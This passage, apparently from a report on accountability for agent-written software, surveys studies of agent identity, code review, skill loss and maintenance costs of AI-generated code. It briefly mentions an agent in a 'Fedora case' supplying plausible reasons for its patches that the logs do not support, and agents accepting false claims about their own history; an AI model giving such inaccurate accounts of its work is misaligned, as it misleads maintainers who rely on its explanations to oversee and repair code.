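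The benchmark in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, September 2026) tests a more modest kind of sameness, whether an agent keeps to an identity that somebody has given it. Zhao and Zhao invented 16 identities, each with a name, a mission, an order of values, a form of address for its human collaborator, and a "parent", the identity that came before it. They stored each identity in a file that the agent loaded at the start of every conversation. They gave each of three OpenAI models 32 tests per identity, with a new conversation for each test, and collected 1,536 responses.

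Agents in all 48 combinations of model and identity named their parent correctly when asked directly. When asked to describe who they were and where they came from, only one of the 48 mentioned its parent, and 14 gave their own name. In a follow-up with eight identities and one model, asking for each item raised the number of descriptions that included the name, parent and form of address from none to seven. The agents had the facts but often left them out unless asked for them. A maintainer looking for the successor of a 2026 agent is therefore more likely to find it by asking agents directly about their predecessors.

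The agents did less well at acting on their identities. An AI judge gave them average scores of 56% to 83% for following their stated values and habits in new decisions, and 53% to 70% for resisting false claims about who they were. An agent that accepts a false history could not give a reliable account of its own work. The judge's scores are rough, since a second judge that graded half of the responses scored them 12.5 percentage points lower overall.

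Zhao and Zhao collected only one response per test and used models from a single provider. They didn't move an agent from one model to another, though a real agent would probably change models between 2026 and 2029. The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent remembers its past work or can prove that it did that work.

### Why preserved weights don't preserve a session

Providers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can preserve it too. Keeping the weights is useful, but it doesn't save the information an agent had about a particular patch.

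An agent's model reads the text in the context window, calculates what to write next, and adds that to the text. The weights determine how it does this, but ordinary use doesn't change them. Everything specific to the session is in the text, in any files the agent saves, and in temporary calculations that the system later discards. The preserved weights would be the same if nobody had asked the model to write the cache. Interviewing the model before its retirement wouldn't recover the reasons either, unless someone gave it the records of that session.

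Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that if some future AI systems did have a right to continued existence, the law could still allow a switch that suspended them, as long as it stored both their weights and their state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Continuity for a coding agent would likewise require keeping its notes and transcripts as well as its weights.

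With the old weights, an investigator could still give the 2026 model the same task a hundred times and count how often it left out the expiry date. A high count would suggest that the model tended to omit it, which might help in a claim against the provider, but it wouldn't prove what happened in Okafor's session.

### Answering questions and facing sanctions

Explaining old work doesn't require the agent that did it. If the maintainer gave a newer agent the library's history and the session logs, it could find the discussion of the expiry date and show her the passage. The newer agent would need no money or legal rights, and a state ban on AI personhood wouldn't prevent this. She should read the passage herself, since an agent can produce a plausible reason even when the logs don't contain one, as the agent in the Fedora case did for its patches. Medical journals could likewise use an agent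 to help answer readers' questions and still keep their ban on AI authors.

A sanction has to fall on somebody, but if its purpose is compensation, the money doesn't have to belong to the agent. Insurance that outlasted the Vilnius company, or a trust that the company had to pay into, would compensate the patient just as well, and no court would have to decide which copy of an agent owed her money.

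If the purpose of accountability is to prevent the next fault, a provider can retrain a model that often chooses fields too small for the numbers they must hold. Retraining can work whether or not the model cares about being punished. The provider's customers, its insurer and the courts give it a reason to pay for the retraining.

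## Whether a person can answer for work they did not write or follow

Courts and projects can't yet hold an agent accountable for its work, so they hold people accountable. A sign-off on a patch or a name on a paper implies that somebody can explain the work and fix it. Daniel Okafor signed off on a cache that an agent wrote in less than an hour. If he only skimmed the code, the project can still blame him in 2029, but he may know no more about the missing expiry date than the maintainer who writes to ask about it.

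### Gaps and crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and control it. If a machine keeps learning while it works, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming the manufacturer or the operator would be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

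Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that when responsibility is unclear, people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an accident takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

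One reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did, including things nobody could foresee. The officer would know the risk and could turn down the role. Similarly, Okafor chose to use an agent and to send its patch to the date library.

This reply works well for compensation, because someone can promise to pay for harm they don't understand, as insurers do. It works less well for explanation, since a promise made in 2026 doesn't give Okafor knowledge he never had. The reply also assumes he was free to refuse. An employee whose manager expects 30 merged patches a day is closer to the pilots' position.

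Unlike a weapon, a patch does nothing until somebody merges it, so people can read and test it first. Even if nobody can predict what an agent will write, a submitter who can judge the result has real control over what goes into the library. Experiments can test whether submitters are able to do this.

### What people check before they accept code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. These users checked its work less when they were short of time, when a task seemed unimportant, or when the AI had done well so far. One had asked an agent to build something, tried a few functions and moved on without reading the code. Some knew they were checking less, while others realised only afterwards, including one who discovered that an article the AI had cited didn't exist.

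In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of them. For another two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and for the last two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

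In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks. In 23 of these 65, they did something general, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. This produced evidence that revealed the fault in 35 tasks, and they recognised the fault in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. In the remaining two of the 65, they fixed the fault in other ways.

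One function the agent wrote added up members' charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but one with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero. The cache in the date library has a similar weakness. Looking up the same time zone twice gives the right answer both times, and only a test that changes the zone's rules while the program is running would reveal the fault.

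Participants gave several reasons for accepting code they didn't understand. One understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation", so relied on the tests. Another thought doing the work independently would take too long. A third made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants who had used agents more did no better.

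An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, however.

Short exercises with planted faults don't measure how often people miss faults in their own projects. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A contributor who cares about a library might look harder than someone in a laboratory. But these participants knew that the checks were incomplete and wore eye-tracking glasses, which would probably make most people more careful than usual.

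The study is stronger evidence about approval than about later repair. By the autumn of 2029 the wrong wages have revealed that the cache is faulty, so Okafor doesn't have to discover this himself. Participants who recognised a silent fault usually managed to fix it. His approval in 2026 may therefore have guaranteed little, even if he could repair the code three years later.

### What people learn when AI helps them

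Repairing code without help requires some understanding of how it works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much people learn with AI assistance. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them a chat assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

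The group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill Okafor would need most in 2029. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

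Scores varied widely within the AI group, depending on how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
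| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People in the first and last rows both let the assistant write code, but those in the last row then made sure they understood it. They took less than five minutes longer on average. If that result held up, submitters could use agents and still learn enough to answer for the code. But two people is a very small sample, and participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway.

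The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a much older model than today's. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because a person can hand an agent a task without working out what to ask.

Other trials disagree about the overall effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant improved their scores on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help made later unassisted work worse, mainly for people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The people who benefited in the smaller trial were mostly those who had asked for explanations. These results make it hard to say that using AI leaves a submitter ignorant, but easier to believe that asking only for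 finished code does.

### How closely people review agents' pull requests

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from GitHub's records. These show comments and approvals, but not whether anyone read the code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and people took a visible part in the remaining 16%. Patchy review is not peculiar to agents' work, since in projects with both kinds of pull request, people took a visible part in 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones.

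Many of those pull requests were never merged into a project. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 364 that were, and finds that 79% had no visible exchange of feedback or changes by a reviewer. An investigator in 2029 would therefore often find no discussion to read. The lack of visible review doesn't prove neglect, since a good patch may need no feedback or changes.

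Human review of agents' work may have become more common since 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human work, which is steady at about 14%. However, only the developer who started the agent had examined 40% of agents' pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

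Both ways of counting are useful for long-term accountability. A developer who read the agent's code carefully can explain it later, but if no one else looked at it, the project has nobody to ask once that developer leaves.

Individual reviewers may also become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of their reviews to 37% in the second. They wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written work in the same projects fell over the same period, so the projects hadn't simply become more lenient.

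The agents were improving too, which could have given reviewers good reason to approve more. Reviewers wrote less, but Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, reanalysed the same data and found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. Projects may also now be reviewing more of their agents' work while each reviewer looks at it less closely.

### How accountability changes what contributors do

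Holding people responsible might solve some of this by making them check more carefully. Bartsch, Lother and colleagues interviewed 26 developers of popular open-source AI software for *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (2024). Most such projects use licences that free contributors from legal liability, but many of the developers still felt accountable. They felt more accountable when other projects depended on their code, when an employer paid them to write it, or when future employers might look at it. One worried that a mistake could "waste hundreds of hours of other developers".

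Developers who felt accountable said they examined their code more carefully and were more willing to fix reported bugs, but they were also less keen to contribute. Volunteers saw accountability as an unpaid obligation, and one maintainer said that if people had to answer for everything they shared, "nobody would make open source work".

Bartsch and colleagues relied on developers' self-reports and didn't measure the quality of their code. If the developers were right, a strict rule would probably work better on Okafor, whose employer pays him, than on a volunteer. Maintainers of a project with 500 open pull requests might be glad to receive fewer. But the rule could drive away conscientious volunteers, who take the duty seriously, more than people with disposable accounts, who don't expect to be around to fulfill it.

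### Making a named person's responsibility real

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it that made sense for the project, and testing beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a submitter who replied and an identifiable person who would look after the code once it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call the work left to reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". The survey doesn't show whether giving reviewers what they want would help anyone explain the code later.

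Reviewers find smaller changes easier to accept, but they don't necessarily understand them well. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which larger pull requests by agents were less likely to be merged, and in one of them this was true of every agent covered. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the silent faults even though the functions were short.

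**Questions to the submitter.** The best question is about something the tests don't cover. A maintainer could have asked Okafor what the cache would do if a government changed its time-zone rules while a program was running. To answer, he would have had to find the fault or ask the agent, and either way the answer would have been on record. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations understood more, though they chose to ask and were not assigned to. A short call would be a better test when a maintainer has time, because an agent can write the answers, as in the Fedora case.

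**Time to review.** Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra time went on the repair itself, so this doesn't show that a longer review would have caught more. A longer wait before a review also doesn't mean the reviewer pays more attention. In the first study by Yu and colleagues, the typical wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. A better test would randomly give some reviewers half as many pull requests as others and compare how many faults each group found.

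**Authority to refuse.** *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives evidence that a reviewer's approval matters. It compares pull requests by agents and people in five projects, where the same maintainers reviewed both. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and nearly all of those were merged. Maintainers merged only 12% of the agents' unapproved pull requests, but 61% of the unapproved human ones were merged, mostly by their authors.

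Reviewers in these projects could therefore stop an agent's change by not approving it. But this control depends on whose account submits the change. In crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, a deletion stalled when a bot submitted it and was merged when a person did. An employee who can merge their own work could merge an agent's patch under their own name without anyone else's approval. The figures also don't show whether a reviewer could refuse a patch that their manager wanted.

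### An experiment that could settle the factual dispute

None of these studies tested whether submitters could explain or repair their own merged code months later. Researchers could test this with a few projects and contributors who agree in advance to a surprise follow-up.

Each contributor would get a routine task and a randomly assigned way of doing it. Some would write the code by hand, some would give the task to an agent and review the result as they normally do, and some would use an agent but have to answer a maintainer's questions before the merge. Random assignment matters because people probably give agents the work they find least interesting, which they might have forgotten even if they had written it themselves.

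Six months after the merge, the researchers would ask each contributor three things about the code: why it works as it does, what it would do in a case the tests don't cover, and how to fix a newly discovered fault. Contributors would answer first using only the code and their memory, then with the session logs and an agent of their choice. Maintainers who didn't know which group a contributor was in would mark the answers. A missing reply would count as a failure, since a project's maintainers can't get answers from someone they can't reach.

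For comparison, the experiment would also need a programmer of similar skill to each submitter, who had never seen the code, to answer the same questions with the same tools. Hand-written code provides another benchmark, because people forget their own work too.

A study with about 30 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial. For the same chance of detecting a difference half that size, it would need about 115 in each. The researchers could return to the same contributors after three years, though by then many would have changed jobs.

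If submitters who used agents explained their code nearly as well as those who wrote it by hand, Matthias's gap would matter little for software, and projects could reasonably ask submitters to take responsibility in advance. If only the group that had answered questions did well, projects would have a good reason to ask such questions. If submitters did no better than strangers, even with the logs, Elish's worry would be justified wherever a project blamed submitters for not understanding the code. The project could still ask them to arrange or pay for a repair, but a stranger with the same tools could explain the missing expiry date just as well.

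## Whether agent-written code costs more to maintain, and who maintains it

A project has to maintain the code it accepts whether or not anyone can explain it. If agents' code rarely needed repair, it would matter less that a submitter like Okafor couldn't explain his patch, because maintainers would seldom have to ask. To study how much maintenance agents' code needs, some researchers have had agents build on two versions of the same code, one written by a person and one by an agent. Others have followed code in public projects after maintainers merged it.

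### Two versions of the same code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method they call CodeThread in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* With the date library, they would delete the contents of the function that looks up time-zone rules but keep its name and inputs. A language model would describe what the function did, and an agent would write it again from that description. The researchers would then give an agent the same bug report for two versions of the library, one with the original function and one with the agent's, and run the project's tests to see whether the agent fixed the bug in each.

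Patel and colleagues drew the 1,377 real tasks from four benchmarks, which are collections of programming problems with tests for checking solutions. The tasks included bug fixes, new features and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They used rewritten code only if it passed the tests for everything the original could do and failed the tests for the later change, so that the agent still had something to solve in the second step.

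They tested four models, each of which built on its own rewritten code and on the human original. All four models' code passed the screening for 406 tasks. The table shows the percentage of these that each model solved, first on human code and then on agent code, with the difference in percentage points:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | FeatBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
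| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 → 66.7 (−5.1) | 53.1 → 50.0 (−3.1) | 46.3 → 38.6 (−7.7) | 50.0 → 56.2 (+6.2) |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 → 61.6 (−1.0) | 46.9 → 50.0 (+3.1) | 39.0 → 39.8 (+0.8) | 56.2 → 43.8 (−12.5) |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7 → 62.6 (−3.0) | 62.5 → 59.4 (−3.1) | 45.2 → 32.0 (−13.1) | 62.5 → 56.2 (−6.2) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 (−6.1) | 65.6 → 62.5 (−3.1) | 43.6 → 36.7 (−6.9) | 56.2 → 56.2 (0.0) |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was GLM's 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often need longer changes to several files. The differences on FeatBench are weaker evidence because it supplied only 16 of the 406 tasks. Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's loss is two.

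In total, GLM solved 212 tasks on human code and 173 on agent code. Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer on agent code. The fourth model, GPT-5, solved 187 on both, so the effect of building on agent code varies by model.

The drop also varied by type of task. Averaged over the four models, it was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Refactoring depends more on the structure of the existing code than a small fix does, which may be why the drop was largest there. GPT-5 was again the exception and did slightly better at refactoring agent code.

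Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance will have decided some results. Across all the tasks, including those not run with every model, agents succeeded on only one version of the code in 454 cases. They succeeded on the human version in 292 of these and on the agent version in 162. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the split should have been about even.

### What predicted failure

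Programmers often judge how hard code will be to maintain by its length, the number of paths through it, and how deeply its conditions are nested. None of these measures of the rewritten code predicted which version an agent would succeed on.

The clearest warning sign in the code was a change in how it handled bad input and errors. Suppose the date library's human-written function stops with an error when someone asks for a time zone that doesn't exist, but the agent's version uses London time without reporting an error. Both might pass the existing tests, but a later fix that relies on the error will work only on the human version. When the agent's code differed from the human version in this way, the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human version were 1.83 times as high.

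Agents were also more likely to fail on the agent code alone when they made a larger change to it than to the human code, and when the task was easier. All the measures together explained only a small part of the results. An AI judge examined 262 cases in which the agent's code behaved differently from the original and the later task failed only on that code. It traced the failed test to the changed behaviour in 54 of them, about a fifth. The cause of most of the other failures is unknown.

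The experiment also favoured the human code. The project's developers wrote the later tests with the original function in place, and an agent could match the original's error handling only as far as the description mentioned it. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar behaviour rather than bad code. Real projects have the same problem, though, because other parts of a library depend on how its functions behave, including in ways nobody has written down or tested.

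No humans built on agent code in the experiment. That would have required many developers, and Patel and colleagues left it for later work. Their results are therefore more useful for predicting how well an agent would maintain the cache in 2029 than how well Moreau would. The experiment also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in 2025. A maintainer in 2029 would presumably use a much better model, which might make fewer mistakes on either version.

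### How long code lasts after a merge

Experiments like this can't show how often anyone needs to change agents' code in practice. To find out, researchers have used survival analysis, a method from medicine for comparing how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. A line of code's life starts when a maintainer merges it and ends when somebody changes or deletes it. A line that nobody has touched by the end of the study counts as having lasted at least that long.

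Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that 75.8% of lines of code written by agents were still untouched at the end of their study, compared with 65.6% of lines written by people. But the agents' lines tended to be newer, so there had been less time to change them, and the difference doesn't show that they were more durable.

A hazard ratio avoids the problem by comparing lines that have survived equally long. Suppose that, a month after merging, developers change 10 out of every 1,000 human-written lines that are still untouched. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 8 out of every 1,000 untouched agent-written lines of the same age, and a ratio of 1.5 means they change 15. Studies usually report an average ratio over the whole period, with a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the study hasn't shown a difference.

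*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used this method to test whether developers soon replace the code that agents write. Its data came from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025, plus a much smaller number from people. AIDev identifies agents by signs such as the name of a bot account, which don't prove who wrote each line. The researchers checked 325 of the agents' pull requests and found that the agent had made substantial changes in 89% of them.

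The researchers followed about 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They compared agents' code only with human code in the same project, because some projects rewrite all their code faster than others. They also separated Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer, from four supervised assistants (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), whose tasks a developer starts and reviews.

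Xia and Miller also compared code within projects. They used different data, from 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and treated all agents as one group. The main results of both studies were:

| Study | Code and type of change | Hazard ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | All agents, any change | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Supervised assistants, any change | 0.76 | 0.65–0.87 |
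| Rahman and colleagues | Devin, any change | 0.95 | 0.82–1.11 |
| Xia and Miller | All agents, any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Xia and Miller | All agents, corrective changes | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |

Neither study supports the idea that agents' code is disposable. In the first, developers changed the supervised assistants' lines about a quarter less often than people's. That result comes mostly from Copilot and Codex, because Cursor and Claude Code had too few pull requests to judge. The rates were the same in the first two weeks, and the gap was widest after three months.

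The second study found no clear difference in how often developers changed the code, but agents' lines received more corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier work.

### How one large change can alter the result

Rahman and colleagues gave each pull request the same weight, however many lines it added. They explain why with a hypothetical project that has 100 pull requests from people. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody ever changes them. The share of code that has been changed is 91% if every line counts equally, which makes the code look short-lived, but only 1% if every pull request counts equally.

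Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The date library's maintainer probably wants to know what will happen to a typical small patch like Okafor's, so she should count pull requests. A company estimating how much code it will have to rewrite should count lines.

The choice also mattered in the real data. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, the ratio for all agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91, with a range from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference was no longer clear. Devin's result was especially sensitive to this choice because a single pull request supplied over 40% of its lines.

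### The same code analysed 88 ways

Weighting is only one of the choices that can change the result. In November, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, returned to the code from their first study and analysed it in 88 ways, half for the supervised assistants and half for Devin. They varied how to track a line that moves, which changes to count, how to weight the code, and whether to compare it within projects or across all of them. The results were:

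| Agents | Lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

The result for the supervised assistants holds up fairly well. Estimates of how much longer their code lasted vary, but only one analysis suggests that developers changed it sooner. For Devin, most analyses found no clear difference, but this doesn't show that its code lasts as long as people's. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and within them the researchers could reliably have detected a difference only if developers changed Devin's lines less than a third as often as people's, or more than three times as often.

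The results for Devin depended most on how uncertainty was estimated. One commit can change thousands of lines in a project, so changes to those lines are correlated. When every line was treated as independent, Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Allowing for the correlation within projects reduced this to three, about as many as would be expected if the agent and human labels were assigned at random.

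Poor tracking can also record changes that never happened. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and software that tracks lines by number may record them all as changed. After checking 300 lines by hand, the researchers estimated that 36% of the changes recorded by this method were real, compared with 99% for a method that followed the line itself.

The re-analysis also helps explain a contrary finding. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Popescu and colleagues, which followed new code for up to three weeks. Human commits were more likely to keep all their lines than commits from any of the five agents studied, though the differences were small. Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own data. After three weeks, 92% of human lines were intact, compared with 82% for Claude Code, 89% for Devin, 93% for Codex and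 96% for Copilot. Within the same projects, Copilot's code lasted longer than people's, and no other agent showed a clear difference. The differences Popescu and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect which projects use which agents.

Projects vary widely. In Weave, a toolkit for developing AI applications, developers changed 17% of the lines written by the supervised assistants and 93% of those written by people. In Mini QR, which makes QR codes, they changed 73% of the assistants' lines and 1% of people's, although the assistants had written only 30 lines. A maintainer would learn more from her own project's history than from any of these averages.

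### Whether agents' code needs more bug fixes

Corrective changes matter more to a maintainer than changes in general, because someone who edits a line to add a feature isn't necessarily fixing its author's mistake. Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes is therefore the best evidence from real projects that agents' code takes more work to maintain. The absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points, as bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days.

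The result depends on correctly identifying why each change was made. Rahman and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison on their own data, sorting commits in two ways. When they sorted commits by keywords such as "fix" in their messages, agents' code appeared to need fewer corrections, with a ratio of 0.68. When language models read and sorted the commits, agents' code appeared to need more, with a ratio of 1.37. Neither result ruled out there being no difference.

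The 1.37 figure deserves more trust because the language models agreed with a person's labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keywords did much worse. Xia and Miller labeled commits with a mixture of rules and a language model, and those labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 commits. Agents' code probably attracts more bug fixes, but the increase could be anything from about 5% to more than 100%.

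Fixing faults is only part of maintenance, so total maintenance work would rise by a smaller percentage than the number of fixes. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the commits that changed lines in their data fixed a fault, whether agents or people wrote the lines. If such fixes became 49% more common and other changes stayed the same, the total number of changes would rise by about 12%. If hours rose in proportion, that would be just enough to cancel the two-hour gain from an accepted patch in the earlier worked example, where the contributor never returned. However, none of these studies measured hours, and a one-line fix can take a day to find.

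Xia and Miller also found that when a project's share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by people alone, so people did some of the extra repair work.

For every extra 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, developers changed agent-written lines about 6% more often relative to human-written lines. Reviewers may catch problems that would otherwise need fixing later. But a team in a hurry might both skip reviews and give its agents poor instructions, so requiring reviews wouldn't necessarily reduce later changes by as much as this difference suggests.

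Agents' code also triggered more warnings from a security scanner, 14% more per line overall and 51% more for the most serious kind. Scanners raise false alarms, and many of these warnings may never lead to a repair. But they suggest that some of the code nobody has changed yet will need maintenance later.

### Who makes the repairs

Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether people or agents maintain agents' code. Rahman and colleagues report that Sawada and colleagues studied later commits to files that agents had created and found that people did about 83% of the maintenance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied pull requests that fixed an agent's earlier work within 30 days and found that the same agent made about 70% of the fixes.

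Rahman and colleagues' count is close to Sawada's. People made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that changed agent-written lines. When an agent changed them, it was nearly always the agent that had written them. For example, Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits to its own code.

They then tried other ways of counting, including one close to Takerngsaksiri's, which counts follow-up pull requests within 30 days. By that measure, agents did 25.5% of the follow-up work on Devin's code and 13.3% on the supervised assistants' code. Agents never did more than 30% under any combination of unit and period in the main comparison.

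The remaining disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed fixes, while the other two studies counted every kind of change. Such fixes were also rare. Rahman and colleagues report in their first study that they followed only 3.7% of agents' pull requests and 2.3% of people's within 30 days. Agents could therefore make most of these early fixes while people did most of the work overall.

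Xia and Miller found a larger role for agents in bug fixing. Agents changed nearly half of the agent-written lines that bug fixes modified, counting commits that named an AI tool as co-author. Including co-authors made a modest difference in Rahman and colleagues' data, lowering the human share of changes from 87.7% to 83.7%. Xia and Miller's data also run five months later, and agents may have taken on more of the maintenance in that time.

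An agent that returns to change its own code may share only a name with the agent that wrote it. Copilot's changes to its own code typically came six weeks after the original merge, almost certainly in a new session. Devin typically returned within three days. The researchers examined 20 of Devin's returns and found that 14 were closer to finishing a job than to repairing it later, because they continued the original work or moved on to the next in a series of similar tasks.

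The human figures have a similar weakness. Many developers don't disclose their tools, so a commit from a person's account may contain code that an agent wrote. This matters less for accountability than for measuring labour, since a person still submitted the repair under their own name.

Rahman and colleagues also recorded only whether a person or an agent made each change, so their figures don't show whether the person who repaired an agent's code was the one who had submitted it. A fix to the cache would count as human maintenance whether Okafor came back to make it or Moreau took over maintaining his code.

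### Why unchanged code may not be sound

For almost three years, the date library's cache would count in a survival study as code that had lasted, although the fault was there from the first day.

Rahman and colleagues point out that a line can stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found what is wrong with it. They looked for signs of hidden faults by checking why developers changed other lines. If agents' faults were only taking longer to appear, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agents' code. They found little difference, with bug fixes making up 35.6% of changes to agents' code and 32.5% of changes to people's. But this test can't detect a fault that stays hidden for years, like the one in the cache.

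Code can also last because it is in a part of a project that developers rarely change. About 36% of the supervised assistants' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of people's, and developers changed lines in test files less often. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted for this and for how active each file had been, the ratio for all agents rose from 0.83 to 0.88. So the choice of files explains some, but not most, of the apparent durability of agents' code.

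Agents' code may also survive longer because it is harder to maintain, a possibility these studies couldn't measure. Developers sometimes work around code they don't understand, and they may do this more often with agents' code. Researchers could check by asking developers which files they avoid, or by looking for new code that duplicates an old function instead of changing it.

Frequent changes aren't always a bad sign either. Developers keep improving the parts of a program that people use most, so a useful feature may change a dozen times in its first year.

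### Newer agents, private code and longer periods

The AIDev pull requests date from before August 2025, and the agents have changed a lot since. By the first half of 2026, Devin was opening pull requests in only six of the 215 projects that Rahman and colleagues studied. Google's Jules, which AIDev doesn't include, had about 76,000 pull requests merged across GitHub in the same six months. Xia and Miller's data are newer but end in May 2026, and a big improvement in one agent might not show in their pooled figures.

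A new study would need to record which model wrote each change and how closely a person supervised it. GitHub's public data doesn't show the level of supervision, because Codex's pull requests appear under its users' names and nearly all of Copilot's appear under Copilot's name, however much the user did. Signed process records like those Kainan and Hershman propose could show it, if enough projects kept them.

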